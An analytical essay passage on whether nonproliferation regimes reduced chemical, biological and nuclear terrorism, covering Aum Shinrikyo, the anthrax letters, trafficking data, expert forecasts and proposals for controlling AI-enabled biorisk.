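Supply controls did not stop the Rajneesh commune's attackers, because the commune had a medical laboratory that could buy the bacteria legally. Health officials investigating the outbreak at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned it was an attack a year later, only because Rajneesh fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them. The harm stayed low mainly because the attackers wanted to make people ill rather than kill them.

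None of the barriers the attackers faced came from the BWC. The United States had been a member for nine years but had no law against private biological weapons, so prosecutors relied on other offences, including tampering with consumer products.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a more serious threat. The cult wanted to kill large numbers of people, and it had money, trained scientists and several years to work. Starting in 1990, it tried to make biological weapons and released the results several times in and around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone.

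Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied these failures in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) with the help of former insiders, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that working with bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's biological programme therefore seems to have failed because its members lacked tacit knowledge, and no treaty had caused that lack. Japan had outlawed biological weapons in 1982 to implement the BWC, but its police did not notice the programme.

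The cult's chemists did better. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, describes three sarin releases within about a year. In March 1994, cult members tried to kill a rival religious leader but contaminated themselves instead. That June they killed seven people in Matsumoto. On 20 March 1995 they attacked the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, many of them only slightly.

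Almost every barrier that a government could have put in the cult's way was missing or failed. The cult bought its chemicals through front companies, and Japan had no law against making sarin. The CWC, which would have required such a law, did not take effect until 1997. After the Matsumoto attack, the police spent months suspecting a local man whose wife was badly injured by the gas. They found traces of sarin near the cult's main compound late in 1994 but did not raid the compound before the Tokyo attack.

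The police investigation came late but still seems to have saved lives. When a newspaper reported the traces in January 1995, the cult destroyed most of its sarin. Two months later, after learning that the police were about to raid it, the cult rushed to make more for the Tokyo attack, and this batch was weak. The nonproliferation regime had no part in the investigation, although a law against chemical weapons might have helped by giving the police grounds to act sooner.

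Aum also sought nuclear weapons. It bought land in Western Australia where it hoped to mine uranium, and a senior member's notes included a question about the price of a Russian warhead. It never obtained a weapon or fissile material. Of all Aum's efforts, this is the one where the regime has the best claim to some credit, because governments were guarding the material that the cult could not make. But Russian guards were lax in those years, and the cult may never have found anyone able to sell it a weapon or material.

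### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

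If the FBI was right, the usual barriers did not apply to Ivins. He had authorised access to anthrax and decades of experience with it. The BWC permits defensive research, so the treaty allowed his laboratory, and American rules on dangerous pathogens mostly governed transfers between laboratories. Staff vetting also failed. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him if the army had followed it up.

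The small number of letters limited the deaths, and so did the long courses of antibiotics that doctors recommended for about 10,000 people who might have breathed in spores. The nonproliferation regime was not responsible for either the small number of letters or the medical response.

Congress tightened the rules on who could handle such pathogens, but it also paid for much more biodefence research. By 2008 nearly 15,000 Americans had permission to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Few of them could have caused a catastrophe, but in Sotos's formula the government was lowering each person's chance of misuse while increasing the number of people with access, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

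### What the attack databases count

Three famous cases could give a misleading picture, so researchers have tried to list every known attack. POICN, the database behind the earlier table of chemical, biological and radiological plots, covers events since 1990. That table shows no biological attack with a hundred or more casualties because the Rajneeshee poisonings, which had more than seven hundred, took place in 1984.

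The Global Terrorism Database, from the same university in Maryland, counts attacks rather than plots. It lists 33 biological attacks from 1970 to 2019, which killed nine people and injured 806. The Rajneeshees caused more than 90% of the injuries, and the anthrax letters caused more than half of the deaths.

Chemical attacks are more common, and some have occurred since Resolution 1540 was adopted. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to several truck bombs. The chlorine sickened hundreds of people, but the explosions caused most of the deaths. Islamic State later used chlorine and mustard agent in Iraq and Syria. A legal duty to guard chemicals has little effect where the government has lost control of the territory.

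Radiological attacks have caused very little physical harm. In 1995, Chechen separatists left a radioactive source in a Moscow park and told a television crew where to find it, but did not disperse it.

Groups may also prefer guns and ordinary bombs. *Controlling Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Ollapally 2001) summarises research by Jessica Stern, who thought that the obstacles to using unconventional weapons were eroding but expected terrorists to rely on low-tech operations and assassinations rather than catastrophic attacks. The summary appeared in the same month as the first anthrax letters, which fit that description fairly well. If Stern was right, the low rate of attacks is partly due to a lack of interest rather than to guards or treaties.

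### Stolen and smuggled nuclear material

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database records cases in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. States reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 through the end of 2025. NEI Magazine groups these by their connection to crime. The last two columns come from an earlier IAEA fact sheet (2019), cover incidents only through the end of 2018, and exclude small plutonium devices such as smoke detectors and neutron sources.

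| Link to trafficking or malicious use | All incidents, 1993–2025 | Highly enriched uranium, 1993–2018 | Plutonium, 1993–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 12 | 2 |
| Unknown | 1,120 | 3 | 1 |
| None, or unlikely | 3,147 | 18 | 1 |

Only about 1 percent of the incidents up to 2018 involved material that could be used in a nuclear weapon. None of the three cases in 2024 with a likely link to trafficking or malicious use involved such material, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's summary, *IAEAのインシデント及び不正取引データベース(ITDB)に係る2025年版ファクトシートの概要*.

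Most of the rest involved radioactive sources from industry and medicine, often because a thief hoped to sell the device or its metal. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reported that the database includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, about 55 percent of them during transport. In more than half of the transport cases, the material is still missing. Some of it could go into a device that spreads radioactivity, but none of it could produce a nuclear explosion.

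These totals are a poor measure of danger because they also depend on how hard governments look. Reports of stray material rose between 2003 and 2005, when many countries were installing radiation detectors at borders and scrapyards. In 2025 states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older cases.

States report incidents to the IAEA voluntarily, so they may report late or never, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Global Incidents and Trafficking Database*. This separate database collected public reports and gave details that the IAEA keeps confidential. Its researchers Meyer, Lengacher and Oh archived it in *2019 Archive of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database*, but it is no longer up to date, so outsiders have less to check the official figures against.

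### What the absence of a nuclear attack proves

No group or individual has set off a nuclear weapon in the 81 years since 1945. If the yearly rate of such attacks is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would have given less than a 5 percent chance of the record we have seen. The highest rate that survives this test, called the 95 percent upper bound, is the solution of

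(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For 81 years, the bound is about 3.7 percent a year. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent a year would take about 3,000 years without an attack.

The record is compatible with almost no danger of nuclear terrorism, but also with a yearly rate just under 3.7 percent, which would make an attack very likely within a lifetime. The table shows how likely 81 years without an attack would be at different rates.

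| Yearly rate | Chance of no attack in 81 years |
|---|---|
| 4% | 4% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.05% | 96% |

Even 81 years may overstate the relevant period. In the first decades after 1945, very few countries had fissile material, and most of them guarded it closely. If groups had no realistic chance of stealing any until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the record covers 35 years and the upper bound rises to about 8.6 percent.

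The same table shows why we can't tell from zero events whether a regime halved the rate. Suppose we think annual rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent are equally likely. Eighty-one years without an event are about one and a half times as likely at the lower rate, so we should raise our confidence in it from 50 to 60 percent. If the two rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 percent, our confidence in the lower one rises only to 51 percent.

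The record also does not show what the rate would have been without the regime. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, the regime may have halved it from 1 percent or had no effect.

No attack occurred in the 25 years before the NPT took effect in 1970 or in the 56 years since, so comparing the two periods doesn't show whether the treaty reduced the risk. The upper bound on the annual probability of an attack is 12 percent for the first period and about 5 percent for the second, but the second is lower mostly because it covers more years.

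If a regime halved the rate of attacks, an ordinary statistical test comparing equally long periods with and without the regime would require more than fifty attacks across both periods to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rate without the regime were 1 percent a year, each period would have to last about 3,500 years.

Single cases are even weaker evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the cult a key data point because there are so few cases of bioterrorism. But if we treat Aum's biological programme as one failed attempt, the upper bound on a similar programme's chance of success is 95 percent. Counting each release separately would lower that figure, but the releases all failed for related reasons, so they are not independent trials.

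### Thefts, attempts and near misses

Events that fall short of catastrophe are more common, so we can learn more from them. For a group to carry out a nuclear attack, someone has to steal or sell the material, and a buyer has to want a bomb, build it and set it off. The expected yearly rate of attacks is the rate of thefts multiplied by the chance of getting through each later step. If better locks halved the number of thefts and the later chances stayed the same, the expected rate of attacks would halve too, even if no attack ever happened. It would fall by less if the locks mostly stopped casual thieves, whose thefts were less likely to lead to an attack.

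Counting attempts does not by itself lower the upper bound on the yearly rate of attacks. The 89 biological plots in POICN led to no attack with a hundred or more casualties, which limits the chance per plot to about 3.4 percent. If those plots were spread over thirty years, or about three a year, the bound on the yearly rate of such attacks is 10 percent. Dividing 3 by thirty years gives the same figure without counting the plots. Counting attempts is useful when it shows that an earlier step has become rarer or harder.

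There is some evidence from fissile material that nonproliferation regimes can make catastrophic misuse rare without preventing it. In December 1994, police in Prague seized about 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, probably stolen from a Russian institute. *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reports that the smugglers had hidden it for about six months while they looked for a buyer, and that police found them through an anonymous tip. Guards and border controls had both failed, but the uranium was about a tenth of what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

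*Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* also describes how undercover German police intercepted about 0.4 kilograms of plutonium at Munich airport earlier that year. That case is harder to interpret because the police had posed as the buyers. It shows that someone could supply plutonium, but not that any terrorist wanted it.

States have reported no seizure of kilograms of weapon-usable material in the 31 years since 1994, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). There were at least two in 1994, in St Petersburg and Prague. If such seizures had continued even once every ten years on average, the chance of a 31-year gap would be less than 5 percent. Something therefore changed, though there are several possible explanations.

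One possible explanation for the end of large seizures of smuggled nuclear material is that the United States paid for better locks, fences and accounting at Russian nuclear sites. But in 2003 only about a sixth of Russia's weapon-usable material had protection up to American standards, according to *Nuclear Proliferation Risks, New and Old*, an essay by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky in Issues in Science and Technology. Large seizures had stopped in 1994, so the improvements can't explain the whole change unless they began with the most vulnerable sites. Russia's economy also recovered, which gave underpaid nuclear workers less reason to steal. Or smugglers may have become better at avoiding the police.

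Seizures of a few grams have continued. They are less reassuring than their size suggests, because the IAEA found signs that some were samples from larger unsecured stocks. The agency doesn't know how many sales succeeded. If police catch one seller in three, they missed 28 cases in addition to the 14 recorded cases of uranium and plutonium with a confirmed or likely criminal link.

Fourteen cases in 26 years are also too few to show whether a particular law or treaty halved the trade. Thefts of ordinary radioactive sources are common enough for such a test, but they reveal little about who could build a nuclear weapon.

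### When a few attacks cause most of the harm

Even a well-measured fall in the number of attacks may be a poor guide to the change in total harm. Suppose that without a regime there would be 99 attacks that each kill ten people and one that kills 100,000. A regime that stopped all 99 small attacks would reduce the number of attacks by 99 percent but deaths by only about 1 percent, while one that stopped only the largest attack would prevent about 99 percent of the deaths.

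The harm from recorded biological attacks is already unevenly distributed, and the worst possible attack could be far larger than any of them. Suppose that an attack killing ten million people has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. That is an average of 10,000 deaths a year, far more than the total from all recorded biological attacks by groups and individuals. Yet a century would have about a 90 percent chance of passing without such an attack. An estimate based on that century's casualties would miss nearly all of the danger, and nearly all of the value of a regime that prevented the attack.

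## Forecasts and expert estimates

People often use old forecasts to estimate what would have happened without a nonproliferation regime. If experts expected far more proliferation or terrorism than occurred, the regime may have prevented the difference, or the experts may have misjudged the danger. To choose between these explanations, we need to know what each forecaster assumed governments would do.

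### Kennedy's warning

On 21 March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then said it was possible that 15, 20 or 25 nations would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. There were seven nuclear powers at the end of 1975, counting Israel, and there are nine today.

Kennedy was warning about what might happen if governments did not act. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, points out that Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) reproduces a speech from that June in which he said a test ban would help the nuclear powers deal with "the further spread of nuclear arms".

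His figures drew on the secret study that produced McNamara's list of eight likely nuclear states. McNamara thought many more could follow after 1973, because the cost of acquiring nuclear weapons might fall by a factor of two to five. According to Asterisk, forecasters of the time tended to assume that the barriers were technical rather than political. They were largely right about the technology, since CSIS reports that dozens of states could now build a bomb, but they wrongly expected that most states able to build one would do so.

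An earlier forecast helps show how much of the gap was error, because its deadline passed before most of the regime existed. In a debate with Richard Nixon in October 1960, Kennedy said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964. Four countries had nuclear weapons then, and only China joined them by the deadline. The NPT, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the American sanctions laws all came later, so they can't explain why at least five of the expected newcomers didn't appear by then. Kennedy may have meant only that these nations would be able to build a bomb, which would make the forecast less wrong.

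Kennedy's 1963 forecast for 1970 was also too high. He feared six new nuclear states by then, but only China and Israel had built weapons when the NPT took effect that March. If forecasts from this period overestimated the number of newcomers threefold even without the treaty, the 11 to 16 that he feared by 1975 become about four or five, compared with the three that appeared. On this rough calculation, the treaty could have prevented one or two new nuclear states by 1975, rather than 8 to 13. The correction may understate the effect of the wider regime, because the superpowers were already putting pressure on their allies before 1970.

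Other forecasts underestimated proliferation. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely get its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one within months. The CIA later expected only one new nuclear state between 1966 and 1976, but there were two, Israel and India. A year after India's 1974 test, the agency listed ten more candidates. Forecasts that change this much after a single test are a poor guide to what would have happened without the regime.

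### Allison's prediction

In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, predicted that terrorists would more likely than not carry out a nuclear attack by 2014 if governments did no more and no less than they were already doing.

Allison repeated the prediction in *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?* (The Washington Times, 2008) and cited two other estimates. The physicist Richard Garwin had told Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20 percent a year. Allison's colleague Matthew Bunn had used a model to estimate a 29 percent chance of a terrorist nuclear attack over ten years.

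None of these attacks has happened, which is much stronger evidence against Garwin's estimate than against the others. At 20 percent a year, the chance of no explosion from 2007 to 2026 was about 1.4 percent. At Allison's estimate of 50 percent per decade, the chance of no attack from 2004 to 2026 was about 22 percent. Bunn's estimate gives about an even chance of twenty years without one.

Allison's condition makes his prediction even harder to test, because governments did not just continue what they were doing. Between 2010 and 2016, leaders from about fifty countries held four summits on nuclear security, and several countries, including Chile, Mexico and Ukraine, gave up the last of their highly enriched uranium. These measures may have prevented an attack, or there may never have been much chance of one. Allison did not estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk, so we can't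 check whether governments did enough to explain why no attack happened.

### The Lugar survey

Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a survey to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives the results from the 85 who replied, including former defence secretaries, weapons inspectors and Allison. The table shows their estimates for the following ten years.

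| Event somewhere in the world | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) found that none of the attacks Lugar asked about had happened. The 2007 chlorine truck bombs in Iraq came closest. Whether they count is debatable, because Lugar asked about chemical attacks with "numerous fatalities" and did not set a number.

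Lugar put the combined risk of all four kinds of attack as high as 50 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten. Near the end of the first five years, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the survey's five-year estimates to hold. That test is too strict, because a 50 percent forecast also implies an even chance of no attack. If the risk had stayed at 70 percent per decade, the chance of two decades without any of these attacks would have been 9 percent. The experts therefore probably overestimated the danger, but the record doesn't prove it.

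The experts did worse on nuclear proliferation. Their median forecast was two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only North Korea has tested its first weapon since the forecast, and some of the experts may already have counted it as a nuclear state. Of the 63 who answered the twenty-year question, only three expected fewer than two new nuclear states.

This error is weak evidence about the value of the regime as a whole. The treaty, the inspectors and the export controls were all in place by 2005, and the experts knew about them, so their forecasts already assumed a regime. The regime could account for the gap between the forecast and actual number of nuclear states only if it performed much better than they expected.

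The averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed. Scouras notes in *Framing the Questions* that estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Four experts thought an attack was certain. An unusually large number gave answers between 50 and 59 percent, and nobody knows why because the survey didn't collect reasons. Some may have answered "50 percent" to mean they had no idea.

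Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. He had chosen the experts himself, and he ran the survey to draw attention to nonproliferation. None of the experts he surveyed thought their country spent too much on it. In an appendix to the study of the survey, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued in 2005 that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk because it makes their expertise more valuable.

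People who cited the survey often dropped the caveats. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, ran a headline that presented Lugar's 70 percent figure for all four kinds of attack as the chance of nuclear terrorism. Allison noted that Bunn's model gave the same 29 percent as the survey's average. But the answers varied so widely that their average could easily have matched the model by coincidence, and Allison's own answer may have been among them.

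### Were the fears exaggerated from the start?

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that people had exaggerated the danger of nuclear weapons since 1945. In his view, most governments avoided the bomb because it was expensive and of little use to them. He also thought fear of proliferation had done great harm, most of all by helping to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

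Mueller argued that nuclear terrorism was unlikely by listing about twenty steps that a group would have to complete, from finding fissile material and people who could build a bomb to delivering the bomb without being caught. If the group had a 50 percent chance of completing each step, its chance of completing all twenty would be about one in a million.

The result depends heavily on the 50 percent chance of success at each step. If that chance were 90 percent, the group would complete every step about one time in eight. The steps are also related, since a group with enough money and skill to complete one is more likely to complete the next. The result applies to a single attempt, so the yearly risk depends on how many groups try as well.

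Allison's reply focused on motive. Osama bin Laden had called obtaining weapons of mass destruction "a religious duty", and the 9/11 Commission found that al-Qaeda had been trying to get nuclear weapons for at least ten years. This is good evidence that al-Qaeda wanted a bomb, but not that it could have built one.

Even if Mueller was right that the chance of success is tiny, the regime may be part of the reason. Several of his steps are difficult because governments guard fissile material, watch borders and run undercover operations. If these measures cut the chance of success from 80 to 50 percent at each of five steps, they would reduce the overall chance by about 90 percent. Mueller's estimate is therefore a reason not to panic, but it doesn't justify removing these measures.

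Defenders of the warnings reply that the warnings prompted the controls that kept them from coming true. This is plausible for proliferation, because governments tightened export controls after India's test, but less convincing for Allison's own prediction. His 2008 article credited Resolution 1540 and the programme that Lugar and Senator Sam Nunn created to secure Soviet weapons. The programme dates from 1991 and the resolution from April 2004, both too early to be responses to his book.

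Dirty bombs offer a rough test of this reply. If controls were the main thing preventing attacks, we would expect attacks where controls were weakest. International rules for protecting radioactive sources are weak, and thieves still steal these sources. The experts in Lugar's survey accordingly thought a dirty bomb was the most likely of the four attacks, but no dirty bomb attack occurred. This suggests that the experts overestimated terrorists' desire or ability to use such weapons.

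### Forecasting the effect of controls

In a 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute, which researches ways to improve forecasts, asked how much a particular set of controls would reduce the risk. Kennedy, Allison and the experts Lugar surveyed did not estimate this.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had predicted political events unusually well. It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI gained certain abilities, and if governments and companies adopted certain controls. The experts' median answers are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The last column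 shows the cumulative risk if each yearly rate lasted for a decade.

| Scenario | Risk in 2028 | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with controls | 0.4% | 4% |

The study's abstract gives only the 1.5 and 0.4 percent figures, but the reduction to 0.4 percent is from 1.25 percent. The controls would require companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary and to stop users from getting around the safeguards. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

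By these estimates, the controls would remove almost nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added, and about two-thirds of the total. Since each epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, this would prevent an average of at least 850 deaths a year. The experts' answers support the claim that controls can make catastrophe much rarer. But the remaining risk of 0.4 percent a year adds up to about 33 percent over a century, which is hard to call tolerable.

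*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a separate model and reaches similar figures for epidemics caused by a lone attacker. It estimates that the yearly risk of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent if AI helped many more science graduates make pathogens and plan attacks. That would mean about 12,000 more deaths a year on average, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model reached similar medians, but they had already seen its reasoning, so their agreement is only modest support.

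### The 2026 update

The median participant in the 2025 study did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. The researchers then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would now imply a yearly risk of 1.5 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

A later group of forecasters gave a lower figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though AI had improved and the question was broader. The question included laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage even if fewer than 100,000 people died. The experts in the 2025 study may have given a higher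 figure because, when they imagined AI passing the virology test, they pictured AI that had advanced in many other ways too. The two groups may also simply have had different views.

After 65 of the forecasters learned that AI had given novices little help in a laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues did not ask the 2025 question about controls again, so the estimate that controls would reduce the risk to 0.4 percent still comes only from the original 46 experts. Those experts were about 3 percent of the people invited, and people willing to spend hours on such a survey may be unusually worried about biological risk.

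### How much the small numbers mean

The median estimate in the later survey was 0.3 percent, but the forecasters disagreed enormously. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less (at most one outbreak in 20,000 years), while another quarter put it at 1 percent or more (at least one in a century). Governments that care about expected deaths should consider the high estimates as well as the median, because a few high estimates can raise the average considerably.

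We can't tell from history which forecasters are right. Many scientists think the 1977 flu pandemic, which killed perhaps 700,000 people, began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. If so, it counts as a human-caused outbreak under the broader definition, and one such outbreak in about eighty years suggests a yearly rate of around 1.25 percent, four times the median forecast. But nobody released that virus to cause mass harm, so we can learn almost nothing from it about the rate of misuse.

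Forecasters also can't learn much from whether the event happens. It would take about 350 years without an epidemic to favour a yearly risk of 0.4 percent over one of 1.25 percent by twenty to one.

Assumptions about policy are still a problem in newer forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave AI a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to push governments to act before anything so deadly happened. Their estimates already include some of the benefit of future controls, so they don't measure the risk without those controls.

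Researchers can give forecasters quicker feedback by asking about events whose outcomes will soon be known. Before the laboratory trial, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 27 percent of novices with AI to complete three core tasks, but only about 5 percent did. The virologists' median forecast was 40 percent and the superforecasters' was 16 percent. The fifteen people who predicted the trial best also gave a lower median risk of a human-caused outbreak, 0.18 percent before the results and 0.10 percent afterwards. Their estimates deserve somewhat more weight because they predicted the trial well, but predicting how novices perform in a laboratory is a different skill from predicting whether anyone will attack.

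## Technologies that become cheaper, and the case of AI

McNamara expected nuclear weapons to get cheaper, and in one respect they did, because enriching uranium now takes far less electricity and space than it did in 1963. But a uranium bomb still needs about as much uranium-235, and producing 25 kilograms of it, the IAEA's threshold, still takes about six tonnes of natural uranium. Governments could therefore keep counting and guarding the material even as enrichment machines improved. AI has no ingredient like this, because anyone who has a copy of a model can copy it again for almost nothing.

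### Centrifuges and lasers

Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. For decades after the Second World War, American plants separated it mainly by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly more often. The first diffusion building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was about 800 metres long, and such plants gave off so much heat that they were hard to hide.

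A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, and each machine passes slightly enriched gas to the next. Making 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for weapons takes roughly 13 million kilowatt-hours of electricity by diffusion but only about 270,000 by centrifuge, which is what 25 American homes use in a year. The gas inside a centrifuge is below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mostly lets air in, and little uranium escapes for inspectors to find. A centrifuge plant also holds very little gas, so its operators can switch from reactor fuel to weapons material in days. A diffusion plant would need months, which would give inspectors more warning.

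Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain near Qom and declared it to the IAEA only in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced its discovery. Western intelligence agencies had found the plant when routine inspection could not, as with the five secret programmes described earlier. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, argued in 2014 that most countries could by then build simple centrifuges without foreign help, which would make export controls much less useful than they were against Libya.

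Laser enrichment could be even harder to detect. A laser tuned to a precise wavelength affects uranium-235 and leaves uranium-238 almost untouched, so a plant might need fewer stages and a smaller building. In 2010 the American Physical Society asked US regulators to assess the proliferation risk before licensing such plants. The regulators declined, and in 2012 they licensed one in North Carolina that its owners never built. More than twenty countries have studied the method, and both South Korea and Iran secretly enriched small amounts of uranium with lasers, but no country is known to have made enough for a bomb this way. The method has spread slowly, despite looking cheap in theory, because the lasers are difficult to build and keep running.

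Centrifuges made enrichment harder to detect, but they had less effect on the number of nuclear states. Of the four countries that built their first weapons after 1970, only Pakistan made the material with centrifuges. South Africa used a different enrichment process, and the other two used plutonium. Most governments did not want a bomb, and a centrifuge programme still needs tonnes of uranium and thousands of precision parts.

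### Denial or delay

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a nonproliferation regime for AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They want to keep terrorists and other malicious actors from using AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids, and they propose three kinds of control:

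- Compute security would treat advanced AI chips rather like fissile material. Governments would license sales and track where chips go, and the chips themselves could help confirm their location.
- Information security would protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from thieves and disloyal staff. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.
- AI safeguards would make models less likely to help with an attack, for example by training them to refuse and by checking who is using them.

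Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that more capable AI could help attackers cause mass deaths and that some attackers will try. But she objects to the goal of indefinitely keeping a dangerous capability from spreading. The cost of training the best model rises each year, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A gaming chip in a laptop can often do a task that required a world-class computing cluster a few years earlier.

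Toner therefore distinguishes controlling the frontier (the most advanced models at any time) from controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. Chip controls can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but preventing misuse would eventually require stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, which chip controls can't do.

She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A regime that tried to keep up would become more invasive and less effective every year.

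Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability becomes widely available, to prepare. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. For computer security, they include helping power and water companies strengthen their systems. She also supports better forecasts of which capabilities are coming and limited controls that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new models private for months or years.

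The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, mean a delay of a year or two, partly because they expect AI to advance too quickly for a longer delay to matter. The real disagreement is with those who, like Hendrycks and his colleagues, want to prevent misuse indefinitely.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Toner in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that anyone could enforce nonproliferation, and they think the attempt would do harm by concentrating AI in a few companies, where a single theft or failure could affect everyone. They also argue that a model often lacks the context to identify a harmful request. A persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why, so email filters and trained staff can stop the fraud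 better than the model that wrote the text. They favour resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, because it is useful however AI develops.

The fraud example works less well for biology. A bank can survive thousands of fraudulent emails while it improves its filters, but a society may have no chance to learn from a first engineered pandemic. Defences can also take a long time to develop and produce. The first widely authorised Covid-19 vaccine came almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That was faster than any earlier vaccine, but manufacturing enough for the world took much longer. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and she would not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats appeared within a few years.

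People who release models make a similar argument about cyberattacks. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Both may be right, because a software patch protects every customer who installs it, but hospitals often install patches late.

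### What a year is worth

The growth formula in the section on probability models implies that a regime that keeps out nine of every ten capable actors gains only the time it takes for their number to grow tenfold. That is about 33 years if the number doubles every decade, about three years and four months if it doubles every year, and one year if it grows tenfold every year. At that last rate, keeping out 99 of every 100 would gain only one more year.

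The value of that year depends on when defences will be ready. Suppose 1,000 people could cause a catastrophe today, each has a one in ten million chance of doing so per year, and their number grows tenfold a year. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe before defences make the weapon harmless.

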